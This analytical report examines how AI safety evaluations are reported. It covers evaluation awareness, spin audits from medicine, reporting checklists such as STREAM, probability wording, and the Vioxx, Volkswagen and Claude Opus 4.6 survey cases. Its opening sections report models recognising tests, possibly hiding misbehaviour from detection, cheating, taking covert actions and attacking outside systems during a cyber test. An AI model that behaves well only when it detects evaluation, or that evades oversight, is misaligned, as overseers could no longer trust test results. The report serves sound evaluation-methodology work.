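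Testers can count how often a model mentions the test in its written reasoning, and how often its internal activity shows signs that it recognises the test. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of published findings, gives both measures for Claude Mythos Preview. Comments about being tested were about 30% more common than with Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed this more to extra refusals and a new way of phrasing them than to a large change in how the model reasons about tests. In about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests, internal signs suggested that the model privately considered it might be in a test.

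The two numbers are nearly the same, but one is a relative increase in remarks and the other is a share of transcripts. If a report gives only "30% evaluation awareness", readers can't tell which it means.

Neither number measures how much the model's behaviour changed, which a reader needs to know to correct a score. If a model misbehaves in 1% of all test runs, but never in the share r that it recognises as tests, its misbehaviour rate in the other runs is 1% / (1 − r). That is 1.4% if r is 29%, and 20% if r is 95%.

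A test with no failures is weaker evidence if the model recognised some of the trials as tests. If a model passes 300 independent trials but recognised 29% of them, only the other 213 are much evidence of how it behaves when it thinks the situation is real, and the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate rises from 1% to 1.4%. If it recognised 95% of them, only 15 trials are left and the limit is 18%.

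These corrections are too optimistic if the scenarios a model recognises as tests are the ones most likely to make it misbehave. Most of Mythos Preview's clear written remarks about being tested came in extreme scenarios, such as one in which testers told the model that a misaligned AI had stolen it, or in scenarios that openly hinted at a test. The runs in which a model does not suspect a test may therefore be those that gave it little reason to misbehave. Simply comparing them with the other runs can mislead for the same reason.

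Experiments are a better way to estimate how test awareness affects behaviour. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* describes how researchers located the internal activity linked to test awareness in several open models, increased or decreased it, and observed how the models then performed on safety tasks. Anthropic also tried inhibiting Mythos Preview's internal representations of being tested. However, changing a model's internal activity may affect more than its test awareness. These experiments also require the kind of access to a model's internals that its developer has, so an outside tester who can only send prompts and read responses cannot run them.

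Testers without that access often count how many times a model writes that it is being tested, but this is a poor substitute. *Eval-related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts* reports a study of 32,000 responses from six models. Test-like wording in the prompt was a more reliable predictor of changes in the models' refusal rates than awareness expressed in their written reasoning. The study is correlational, as its author points out, but it is a reason not to assume that a model is unaware of a test because it doesn't mention one.

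Apollo Research, another safety testing group, had this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Transformer, Sol mentioned that it was being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 did. Sol may have recognised fewer tests, or it may have recognised them without mentioning it, a possibility OpenAI raised in its system card. A report can say that Sol mentioned tests less often, but saying that it was less aware of them would be a guess.

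METR took some comfort in Sol's open cheating, because OpenAI had caught and reported it, which suggests that OpenAI would also catch worse tendencies. METR added that much less misbehaviour in a future model could worry it more, since the model might have learned to evade detection. No test of behaviour can therefore settle whether such a model misbehaves less or hides it better. METR accepts this, and says that telling the two explanations apart would take deep access to a developer's internal systems.

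The problem seems to be growing. In a November study listed in METR's *Notes*, researchers had AI agents examine 19 tests of alignment and 36 tests of ability. Recent models were increasingly good at telling the two kinds apart, often because an environment looked fake or a task looked like a honeypot, a planted temptation to misbehave. This is easier than telling a test from real use, but it would be enough to let a model behave well only when someone was checking its behaviour.

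Recognizing a test does not always make a model look safer than it is. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Apollo found Meta's Muse Spark voiced awareness of being tested more often than any other model it had tested. The model named Apollo and METR in its reasoning and called scenarios "classic alignment honeypots", yet it also took covert actions. A model may even behave worse in a test because it thinks nothing is at stake. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that models attacked outside systems during a British cyber test in July, and that the researchers did not know how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional scenario. Until someone estimates the effect of recognition, a report cannot support the claim that the true rate of misbehavior is higher than its tests show, or the claim that its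 tests show the true rate.

In its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6, METR used a suitably modest label, "Uncertain", for its agreement with the claim that the model could not be hiding misaligned goals. Its main reason was evaluation awareness. A developer could write: "The model misbehaved in 1% of runs. We found signs that it recognised the test in 29% of them. When we suppressed those signs, it misbehaved in 3%." Readers most need the 3% figure, which is invented for this example. If the developer has not run the suppression experiment, the last sentence should be "We have not measured how this affected its behaviour."

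### When "unmeasurable" is an evasion

A developer can call a result unmeasurable even though it could have measured the result and chose not to. The test it ran could not measure the result, but the label misleads readers about why. It would be more honest to write "we did not pay for a better test".

Tests that reduce evaluation awareness are already available. UK AISI used the open-source framework Petri to build a tool that imitates a coding agent at work inside an AI company. Models considered that they might be in a test substantially less often with this tool than with Petri itself. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) used simulated work inside an AI laboratory to test whether four models would sabotage safety research. It also examined separately whether a model tends to wonder if it is in a test and whether it can tell when asked, which reports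 often merge. Developers have little excuse for using crude scenarios and then blaming evaluation awareness for an unclear result.

Repairing a test after a model cheats is also fairly quick. METR can close the loophole, state the rules more clearly and run the affected tasks again. A full evaluation of about 1,000 runs usually takes METR one to two weeks, and repeating a few tasks should take less. The repair may not work, because a model can find a new loophole or cheat without anyone noticing. A tester that has tried one repair and failed has much better grounds for reporting that a result could not be measured than one that has not tried.

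Long tasks are expensive. If METR wanted 50 tasks of 40 hours each, paying three experts $150 an hour to time every task would cost $900,000, not including the cost of designing the tasks or running models on them. A leading developer can afford that, but a nonprofit may not be able to. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* reasonably asks why METR had added so few tasks between 16 hours and five days long, and whether the reason was its priorities or trouble hiring people to design them. The rapid improvement of models is another obstacle. Because of it, Cotra expected in March that METR might struggle to build tasks hard enough to measure models through the end of 2026.

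METR's record suggests how long a developer can reasonably call a result unmeasurable. METR warned about horizons above 16 hours in May and released much longer tasks in November. In May, it was fair to say that nobody had a suitable test. A developer that still relied on the old suite in December and called the result unmeasurable would need to explain why.

The time and information a tester has may also depend on the developer. METR wrote that a more confident assessment of Mythos 5 would require more time, more evaluations and more information from Anthropic. Anthropic controlled the information and the release date. If a developer gives testers a few days and then reports that outside testing was inconclusive, it should also report how long they had.

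Saturation can also lead a developer to replace a test with weaker evidence. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* points out that Opus 4.6 reached the top of the tests that Anthropic had used to rule out a higher level of research ability in earlier models. Anthropic then relied on a survey of 16 of its researchers, who said that the model could not fully do the job of an entry-level remote colleague. Their opinion is worth reporting, but it should be labeled as opinion. Wording such as "Our tests can no longer show that the model is below the threshold, but the 16 researchers we surveyed think it is" would keep readers from mistaking the survey for a test result.

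The label "inconclusive" is most suspect when a developer uses it only for bad news. Suppose a developer calls a high score on a saturated weapons test "inconclusive", but calls a low rate of lying on an honesty test "reassuring" even though the model recognised that it was being tested. Both tests have a known fault, but the developer has applied the label only to the bad result. Critics can make the opposite mistake by dismissing every good result as staged and accepting every bad one.

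A result that could not be measured can also go unreported. METR publishes a model's time horizon once the model is public and METR has an estimate it is confident in. In May 2026, its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a published time horizon. METR says that it has limited capacity and skips some releases, so it may never have tested a model on that list, may still have been testing it, or may have tested it without getting a usable number. With a short label beside each name, readers could tell which of these applied.

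## Studies of overstated reports and of their readers

Medical researchers have counted how often published reports claim more than their results support, and have run experiments on how such reports affect readers. Three projects that examine AI reports, STREAM, Audit Cards and Evaluation Cards, instead count what the reports leave out. Leaving out details is a different fault from exaggerating, and a report can do either without the other.

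### Spin in reports of clinical trials

Isabelle Boutron and colleagues defined spin in *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results* (2010), and later audits adopted their definition. They studied trials that found no statistically significant difference in the primary outcome. A report of such a trial contains spin if its authors use "specific reporting strategies, whatever their motive" to present the treatment as beneficial anyway, or to draw attention away from the nonsignificant result. Because the definition ignores motive, an auditor can apply it without knowing whether a report's authors were dishonest, careless or merely hopeful.

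Khan, Lateef and colleagues (2019) sort the strategies into three groups in *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports*. The examples below are invented.

| Strategy | Report of a drug trial | Report of an AI safety test |
|---|---|---|
| Point to a different result | "Patients under 50 did significantly better." | "The filter blocked every request in French." |
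| Treat "no significant difference" as "no difference" | "The new drug works as well as the old one." | "The new model is no more dangerous than the last." |
| Claim the benefit anyway | "The drug is an effective treatment." | "The filter is an effective safeguard." |

Boutron's team also graded the strength of the spin in a report's conclusions, and *"Spin" in wound care research* (Lockyer, Hodgson and colleagues, 2013) sets out the grades. Spin is high if the conclusion omits the non-significant result, expresses no uncertainty and does not call for more trials, as in "This drug prevents heart attacks." It is moderate if the conclusion omits the result but expresses uncertainty or recommends another trial. It is low if the conclusion acknowledges the result and then softens it, as in "The number of heart attacks did not differ significantly, but the drug is promising and deserves a larger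 trial." The spin in that last example is the word "promising"; the call for a larger trial may be good advice, since a small trial often can't settle the question.

### What the audits found

For the 2010 audit, Boutron and colleagues examined 616 reports of randomised trials published in December 2006. Two readers assessed the 72 that had a clear primary outcome and a non-significant result. Khan and colleagues examined heart trials that six leading journals published from 2015 to 2017. Two reviewers read each report independently, and a third settled disagreements. Lockyer and colleagues used a similar procedure for trials from 2004 to 2009 of treatments for leg, foot and pressure ulcers.

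*Misleading Reporting (Spin) in Noninferiority Randomized Clinical Trials in Oncology* (Ito, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2021) looked at 166 non-inferiority trials of cancer treatments from 2010 to 2019 and selected the 52 that failed to show non-inferiority. One main reviewer and two others judged the reports separately and then discussed their differences.

| Audit | Trials that missed their goal | Spin in the abstract | Spin in the main text |
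|---|---|---|---|
| Boutron and colleagues' 2010 audit, all fields | 72 | 49 (68%) | 44 (61%) |
| Lockyer and colleagues, wound care | 28 | 17 of 27 (63%) | 20 (71%) |
| Khan and colleagues, cardiology | 93 | 53 (57%) | 62 (67%) |
| Ito and colleagues, cancer | 52 | 34 (65%) | 38 (73%) |

The rates are very similar, but they apply only to trials that missed their goal. Khan and colleagues found 229 heart trials with the right design and a clear primary outcome, but checked for spin only in the 93 with non-significant results. Saying that "two thirds of heart trials contain spin" would therefore overstate their finding. Much of the spin was also mild. In the main text, 36 of the 93 conclusions had low spin and only eight had high spin. Among the 52 cancer trials, nine had high spin in the main text, meaning that the authors recommended the treatment without mentioning that the trial had failed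 to show non-inferiority.

Summaries can overstate results more than the papers they summarise. In wound care, six of 27 abstracts had a high level of spin in their conclusions, compared with three of 28 main texts, because authors more often admitted the non-significant result in the full paper. These numbers are small, but they are a good reason to check the executive summary of a long AI safety report against the chapter it summarises.

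*Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* (Singstock, Abdul Khader and colleagues, 2026), the most recent of these audits, covers 71 trials of treatments for myeloma, a blood cancer, all of which began enrolling patients in 2015 or later. Two reviewers checked the report of each trial for spin, and a third settled disagreements. They found spin in 25 reports (35%). This does not show that reporting has improved since 2010, because 46 of the 71 trials had met their goal, and the earlier audits left such trials out. Among the 22 trials that had missed their goal, the reports of 14 (64%) contained spin, about the same share as before. Spin also appeared in the reports of nine of the 46 successful trials and two of the three that had stopped too early to give a result.

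The most common form of spin in the myeloma trials was optimistic language, such as calling a non-significant result "encouraging". Singstock and colleagues also counted it as spin when authors blamed a disappointing result on the trial's design. Readers of Hong and colleagues' trial needed to know that it was too small to settle whether AI helps novices, but under this rule a strict rater could count that honest statement as spin.

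### Where auditors disagree and what they miss

Whether a sentence misleads is partly a matter of opinion, so auditors use a statistic called kappa to measure agreement between two raters. Kappa is 0 if they agree no more often than chance and 1 if they always agree. Khan and colleagues had values from 0.64 to 0.79 for the different sections of a report. At 0.64, two raters who each see spin in about half the reports agree on 82% of them. With 93 reports, they would disagree on about 17, which would have to be settled by discussion or a third rater. A few different verdicts would not change the broad finding that spin is common, but a gap of five or ten points between two audits could come from differences between their raters.

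The audits also defined their grades of spin differently. A conclusion that omits the failed result, uses hedged wording and recommends more research has moderate spin by Lockyer's definition but low spin by Ito's. A difference between audits in the number of conclusions given each grade could therefore partly reflect the definitions rather than the trials.

An audit of trials with a clear primary outcome leaves out reports that never named one. Lockyer and colleagues examined 43 wound-care trials that named no primary outcome. In 37 of them (86%), the abstract claimed that the treatment worked. The main text reported at least one non-significant result in 32, but the abstract did so in only 12. The main texts gave a median of nine outcomes and the abstracts a median of three, so the authors could choose which results to feature. Anyone reporting thirty AI safety tests has the same freedom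 unless they rank the tests in advance.

A trial's funding source was a poor predictor of spin. In wound care, eight of nine abstracts from industry-funded trials had spin in their conclusions, compared with six of 10 from non-profit trials. In the myeloma audit, spin was more common in non-profit trials (eight of 12) than in trials with some industry money (14 of 54). But the non-profit trials had also missed their goals more often, and after the researchers adjusted for this and other differences, the association between funding and spin was no longer statistically significant. Ito and colleagues did find more spin in trials without commercial funding after adjustment, with odds about five times as high, but the interval ran from 1.2 to 22. Khan and colleagues found no significant association. None of these audits could detect failed trials that companies never published.

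All five audits looked for exaggerated benefits. A report that exaggerated a side effect would count as free of spin, so anyone who applies their method to AI safety tests also needs rules for overstated danger. Those rules might cover a headline that presents the worst of twenty results as typical, or a summary that changes "we could not rule it out" to "the model can do it".

### STREAM: what a report of a dangerous ability should contain

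An AI safety report often covers many tests without a single primary outcome, so an auditor can't simply pick out the ones that "failed" and check how the report describes them. A checklist of required information is easier to apply. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) provides one for benchmark tests of chemical and biological abilities. The team wrote its 28 criteria, which fall into six groups, after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies.

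| Group | What the report should give |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The danger that the test concerns, the scores that would settle the matter, and a sample question |
| Test construction and grading | The number and type of questions, the source of the answer key, and how far graders agreed |
| Elicitation | The model version, the active safeguards, and the methods for bringing out its full ability |
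| Performance | Typical or best scores, their uncertainty, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | The scores of human experts, or another point of comparison |
| Interpretation | The conclusion, what would have changed it, a forecast, the time allowed for review, and any disagreements |

A report earns one point for satisfying a criterion, half a point for meeting a stated minimum, and nothing otherwise. Only information in the report itself counts, so readers do not have to search other papers. Developers may leave dangerous details out of the report if an independent party, such as a government institute, confirms it has seen them.

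Five of the criteria bear directly on overstatement. One is that a report should state which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" an ability, and whether the testers chose those scores before running the test. In an example by McCaslin and colleagues, science undergraduates score 60% on a multiple-choice test about laboratory problems. The test is much easier than real laboratory work, so a model that scores less probably lacks expert skill, and the score can rule the skill out. A higher score is only weak evidence of the skill and can't rule it in, because the model may just be good at multiple choice. Once the developer has published this interpretation, nobody can easily present a score of 75% as proof of danger or as a pass.

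Another criterion covers active mitigations, the safeguards running during the test. The report should name them, state whether and how hard testers tried to get around them, and, if refusals affected the result, give the number of questions the model refused.

For uncertainty, the report should give a confidence interval or similar measure and the number of times the testers ran the test. The evaluators choose which interval to give. Suppose a model averages 47% over ten runs of the same 48 questions, with an interval of 42% to 52% for the variation between runs. If the 48 questions are a sample of all the questions an attacker might ask, and each is marked right or wrong, the interval is about 33% to 61%. Either interval could satisfy the criterion, but a claim about the model's general ability needs the wider one.

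The report should also give falsification conditions, the results that would have led the developer to a different conclusion. For full marks, it must also state whether the developer registered them beforehand, publicly or with a credible outside party. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of a developer that will raise its risk rating if at least three of five things happen, such as AI raising novices' success by 30 percentage points or a red team getting past the safeguards in at least 40% of attempts. Such a rule makes it harder to explain away a bad result. However, a developer could set the thresholds so high that no likely result would reach them, and its report could still get full marks.

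Disagreements come under the last group. The report should describe any notable ones and how the company handled them. If there were none, it should say so and describe how the company would have handled them. In the sample text, three of eight safety staff dispute a "medium risk" rating, and an outside panel then supports the rating two to one. A reader who saw only "medium risk" would probably assume much more agreement.

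McCaslin and colleagues stress that STREAM grades the reporting and not the test, so they warn against using the score to judge whether a model is safe. A developer could score 28 out of 28 by perfectly describing a useless test, or close to zero by writing up an excellent one in a single paragraph.

### Three model reports compared with STREAM

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the checklist to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025. Two of the researchers usually judged each test separately before all three discussed it, but only one made the first assessment of the Gemini report. They settled a few disputes by majority vote and, before finishing, invited the companies to object.

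For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one of the three reports described a test that fully or partly met the criterion. That is 70% of the criteria, but it combines the best parts of all three reports, so it does not measure how much of the standard they met. Counting partial successes, the best-reported test of o3 met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it, and the best for Claude 4 met 11 of 23. No test in the Gemini report met more than five of 19.

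No report met the other seven criteria. None printed a sample question, described its elicitation in full or stated which combination of results would have changed its conclusion. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests, but not how it would combine the results.

Some omissions changed what readers could conclude. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which made it look like a modest improvement. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications. Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. One comparison is rough because the experts took a harder version of the test, but the added scores still suggest a far more capable model than the original chart did.

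OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which they had to choose one correct answer. The test's designers later recommended a harder version in which the model has to find every correct answer, and on that version o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier version may have been too easy to show the difference. OpenAI had said which version it used, and the designers had not yet recommended the harder one. The reported scores were accurate, but a reader who concluded from them that o3 was no better at virology than o1 would have been mistaken.

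The comparison has limits. Reed and colleagues chose three of the most detailed reports available, so the average report was probably worse. All three reports predate STREAM. The raters had also helped to write the checklist, so they were judging the reports by their own idea of what matters, and they acknowledge that reasonable people could disagree with some of their verdicts. Their impression was that reports were becoming more detailed, so these counts are not a reliable description of the model cards of late 2026.

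### Audit Cards and Evaluation Cards

STREAM deals mostly with the test itself. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) focused more on the people and conditions behind it. They scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on nine features, giving 0 for no information, 1 for a little and 2 for a thorough account. The average score was 0.86.

Reports scored highest on their limitations (1.30) and on what they had evaluated (1.25), and much lower on the access and resources the evaluators had (0.35) and on integrity, meaning how the evaluators were selected and paid (0.15). Only three of the 20 reports gave any information about integrity, mostly about the people who provided human baselines rather than the evaluators. No report stated when its findings would go out of date, for example after further training of the model.

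A report can score well and still fall short on another checklist. Google's paper on Gemini 1.5 had the highest average, 1.44, although Bowen and colleagues criticised the company for reporting that model's results only with safeguards on. Google DeepMind's other three documents scored between 0.56 and 1.00, so a developer's name does not predict a report's score well. Staufer and colleagues also gave full marks for admitting a weakness, so a report could score 2 for review by saying that nobody had reviewed it and explaining why.

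Reuel and colleagues did a much larger study, using software that gathers published results for AI tests of every kind. Among 50,461 combinations of a model, a test and a scoring method, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. The settings most often missing were the limit on the length of the model's answers and the "temperature", which controls how random they are. For 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark, both the developer and an outsider had published results. The outsiders reported 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers reported none.

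Another figure from the same study looks worse than it is. The median benchmark had information in only three of the 28 fields that Reuel and colleagues consider necessary (10.7%). But they could match only 211 of the 635 benchmarks to a card with background information. For the rest, their software had little to draw on except the results, so the median partly reflects what the software could collect. They also invented one of the empty fields, which records whether a benchmark is still in use, so developers had had little chance to fill it in.

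When several parties report a score for the same model and benchmark, they don't always agree. Reuel and colleagues found a gap above their 5% threshold in 7.2% of such pairs, but in 51.9% of the 181 cases in which several organisations had reported results on the same measure. A fair summary needs both figures, since quoting only one could reassure or alarm readers too much. A gap doesn't prove that anyone made a mistake, because the 5% threshold makes no allowance for chance. If a model has a 70% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, two properly conducted runs will differ by more than five points about 40% of the time.

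The share of missing settings measures how hard a result is to check, not how often results are wrong or exaggerated. Auditors cannot convert any checklist score into a rate of overstatement. To get that rate, they would have to compare each conclusion in a report with its evidence, as the medical auditors did.

### What spin does to readers

Boutron and colleagues tested the effect of spin on doctors in *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results*. They took published abstracts with spin in their conclusions, all from cancer trials that had missed their primary outcome, and rewrote each one without the spin. The ASCO Post's *Abstract ‘Spin’ Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome* reports that 300 clinicians took part, 150 in each group, mostly from Europe and the United States. They were experienced readers who had written, run or reviewed trials themselves.

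Clinicians who read the version with spin rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial on a scale from 0 to 10, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 1.35. They also rated the trial 0.59 points less rigorous, so they apparently sensed a problem with the study and still thought better of the treatment. They were also more interested in reading the full article. The interval includes effects too small to matter, and the researchers measured clinicians' opinions but not what they prescribed.

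The effect was larger among patients and carers who read news stories. *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news* (Boutron, Haneef and colleagues, 2019) compared stories with and without spin. Readers rated the treatment's likely benefit on the same 0 to 10 scale.

| Research behind the story | Average rating with spin | Average rating without spin | Difference (95% interval) |
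|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory or animal studies | 7.5 | 5.8 | 1.7 (1.0 to 2.3) |
| Early trials without random assignment | 7.6 | 5.8 | 1.8 (1.0 to 2.5) |
| Later randomised trials | 7.2 | 4.9 | 2.3 (1.4 to 3.2) |

These differences are two to three times as large as the difference for clinicians. Experts may resist spin better, but the clinicians also read different texts about different treatments, and no study gave both groups the same texts. The results do show that wording alone can change how people judge a treatment, because random assignment makes other explanations unlikely.

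Experiments like these were rare when *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature* appeared in 2017. It reviewed 35 reports on spin. Two dealt with spin's effect on readers, and only one of those examined real decisions. That report compared journal articles about antidepressants for anxiety with the US drug regulator's reviews. Three articles had put spin on trials without a positive result, and the regulator had judged all three trials negative or questionable. Three trials is a very small sample, and the regulator's staff had the company's data as well as its written account. An official who has only a model card is closer to the clinicians' position, though clinicians judging cancer drugs may still be a poor guide to how officials judge AI.

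Telling readers who paid for the research may not help much. Buffel du Vaure and Boutron, in *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, ran a randomised trial with general practitioners and found no evidence that such disclosures had a large effect on the doctors' confidence in a trial's conclusions, though a smaller effect remains possible. Disclosure also lets journalists and regulators look for a pattern across many reports.

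Staufer and Reuel learned about readers of AI reports through interviews. Staufer and colleagues spoke to ten experts, some of whom said that policymakers lack time and technical knowledge and tend to read evaluation reports only at a high level. Reuel and colleagues interviewed 12 people and built a tool that presents the same data in two ways. Researchers can see a list of missing settings, while officials get a summary with sentences such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." Interviewees generally liked the tool, but a reader can like a summary and still misunderstand it. Reuel and colleagues were still planning systematic tests of how well people could use the tool.

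Researchers could measure understanding directly by giving half the participants the invented chatbot's "98.5% safe" and the other half the plain counts, then asking both groups whether anyone had tested the filter in languages other than English. That question has a right answer, unlike a rating of benefit. If 50% of one group and 60% of the other would answer correctly, the researchers would need about 390 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Finding nearly 800 officials who work on AI would be hard, which is one reason to start with students or journalists and report the result as evidence about the people tested.

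### Words for probabilities

Even an accurate summary can mislead if readers attach different numbers to its words. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines "very likely" as a probability of at least 90%, "likely" as at least 66%, "unlikely" as at most 33% and "very unlikely" as at most 10%.

David Budescu and colleagues (2009) asked people to read sentences from an IPCC report and estimate the probabilities intended. Readers tended to give figures too close to 50%, taking "very likely" to mean something less likely than the IPCC intended and "very unlikely" to mean something more likely, even when they had the IPCC's table of definitions. In 2014, Budescu's team published a larger study with members of the public in 24 countries and found the same pattern. In both studies, readers came closer to the intended meaning when the numbers stood beside the words, as in "very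 unlikely (less than 10%)". A table of definitions in an appendix is therefore a poor substitute for putting the numbers in the sentence. Neither study tested whether readers made better decisions afterwards.

US intelligence agencies have their own scale, in a set of rules for analysts called Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203).

| Terms in ICD 203 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
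| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

The two scales conflict. An American intelligence analyst would call a 15% probability "very unlikely", but a climate scientist would call it only "unlikely". A 60% probability is "likely" on the analyst's scale but not on the scientist's. An AI developer that calls a danger "very unlikely" without giving a number could be using either scale or neither.

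Neither scale has enough words for very small risks. The lowest band in ICD 203 goes down only to 1%, and the IPCC's lowest term, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything from 0% to 1%. The IPCC would give the same label to a 1-in-200 chance of catastrophe and a one-in-a-million chance, though the first is 5,000 times as likely. For such risks a developer has to use numbers, and can give a range if a single figure would look too precise.

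ICD 203 also separates the probability of an event from the analyst's confidence in the judgement, and analysts may not put the two in the same sentence. Otherwise, a reader could take "high confidence" in "we have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" to describe how unlikely the attack is. GRADE's wording for medical reviews combines the size of an effect with the certainty of the evidence, but those are different kinds of quantity. A developer following ICD 203's rule could write, with invented figures here: "We estimate the chance that this model causes a catastrophe in the next year at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. Our confidence in this estimate is low, because the model recognised many of our tests."

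## Cases in which a safety claim said more than the tests showed

An auditor who compares a conclusion with its data can see that the conclusion goes too far, but usually can't tell whether the cause was deception, error or loose wording. People who deceive know that their claim will leave readers with a false belief. Those who make an error believe the claim, but have miscounted, missed something or relied on a test that wasn't suited to the question. When the wording is loose, the data are sound but the sentence goes beyond what they support. The remedy depends on the cause, because a good checklist can catch loose wording and many errors, but people who intend to deceive can fill it in falsely.

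Readers can rarely tell from a report what motivated an overstated claim. The motives are clearer in the two cases below from outside AI because internal documents or an admission came out later. Nothing similar has come out about the AI cases, which look like errors and loose wording.

### Vioxx and the missing heart attacks

Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib) as easier on the stomach than older drugs. In its VIGOR trial, 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis took either Vioxx or an older painkiller, naproxen. Claire Bombardier and colleagues published the results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in November 2000. Patients on Vioxx had about half as many ulcers, bleeds and similar problems, but 17 of them had heart attacks, compared with four on naproxen.

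Bombardier and colleagues presented this as a lower rate on naproxen. They suggested that naproxen protects the heart as aspirin does, by making blood less likely to clot. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether naproxen had lowered the rate, Vioxx had raised it, or both. To explain the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent about three quarters of heart attacks, while aspirin prevents about a third in high-risk patients.

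Merck turned this possible explanation into a safety claim in May 2001, when it announced in a press release that it "confirms favorable cardiovascular safety profile of Vioxx". The FDA sent Merck a warning letter that September, calling the claim "simply incomprehensible" given the heart attacks in VIGOR. The agency also objected that Merck's promotion did not tell doctors that the naproxen explanation was only a hypothesis.

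In December 2005, the journal's editors revealed that the article had left out three heart attacks, all in patients on Vioxx. The true count was 20 on Vioxx and four on naproxen. The omission also affected Bombardier and colleagues' claim that the difference was significant only among the 4% of patients who should already have been taking aspirin for their hearts. Among everyone else, they had counted nine heart attacks on Vioxx and four on naproxen. All three missing cases were in this larger group, so its count should have been 12 to four. According to the editors, at least two of the authors had known about the three cases more than four months before publication.

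The researchers replied that the three heart attacks had happened after the cut-off date set in advance for cardiovascular events. But they had kept counting stomach problems for about another month, which gave the drug's benefit more time to show than its harm. Merck had reported the three heart attacks to the FDA in October 2000, so the regulator knew about them before the journal's readers did.

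Later evidence went against the naproxen explanation. When Peter Jüni and colleagues pooled other studies in 2004, they found that naproxen reduced heart attacks by only about 14%. In a separate placebo-controlled trial, 46 patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, strokes or other events caused by clots, compared with 26 on the placebo. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004. In 2007, it agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle lawsuits, without admitting fault.

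People still dispute whether Merck meant to deceive. Suggesting that naproxen might protect the heart was legitimate, but the press release was at best very loosely worded. The omission is harder to explain as an error, because some authors knew about the missing cases. VIGOR would have supported this statement: "Twenty of 4,047 patients on Vioxx and four of 4,029 on naproxen had heart attacks. We cannot tell from this trial whether Vioxx raised the risk, naproxen lowered it, or both."

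### Volkswagen's test mode

Volkswagen advertised its diesel cars in the United States as clean, and they passed the official laboratory test for nitrogen oxides, gases that damage the lungs. In that test, a car runs on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University used portable instruments to measure the emissions of three diesel cars on ordinary roads, and they published the results in 2014. On the road, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, although both passed the test on rollers. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road.

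Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and recalled cars for a software update that did not solve the problem. In September 2015, while regulators were refusing to approve its next models, the company admitted that its software could detect the test. The software recognized a test from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. It ran the emission controls fully during a test and turned them down on the road, where emissions could reach 40 times the limit. About 11 million cars worldwide had such software. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States in 2017.

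This was deception, and more careful wording would not have fixed it. "Our cars met the limit in the laboratory test" would have been true and supported by the data, but coming from people who knew about the software, it would still have misled buyers. An honest version would have been "Our cars meet the limit when their software detects a test, and can exceed it many times over on the road."

More laboratory tests would only have produced more passes. The researchers found the problem by measuring the same cars under conditions that the software did not identify as a test. People at Volkswagen had deliberately programmed the software to behave differently during tests. An AI model may also behave differently when it detects a test, but this alone is not evidence that its developer intended it to.

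### The Claude Opus 4.6 staff survey

In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the AI R&D-4 threshold, which means being able to do the whole job of an entry-level researcher who works remotely for the company. Anthropic's automated tests could no longer show that the model was below the threshold. On one set of research tasks, for example, a score under 0.6 would have ruled the ability out, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.61. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff.

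The main question was whether modest improvements to the model's tools and supporting software could make it a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. The staff first answered as follows:

| Answer | Number of staff |
|---|---|
| Unlikely within three months (less than a 50% chance) | 11 |
| Likely within three months, with such improvements | 3 |
| Already possible | 2 |

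Anthropic then contacted the five people who had not chosen the first answer. Several had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with their choice. For instance, someone might say that the model could replace a researcher but probably couldn't handle week-long tasks, even with human help. Anthropic reported that all five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

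The system card contains this whole account, but elsewhere in it Anthropic gave the result as "0 of 16". In its February risk report, Anthropic wrote, "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." The report's summary of the survey left out the five but referred readers to the system card for details.

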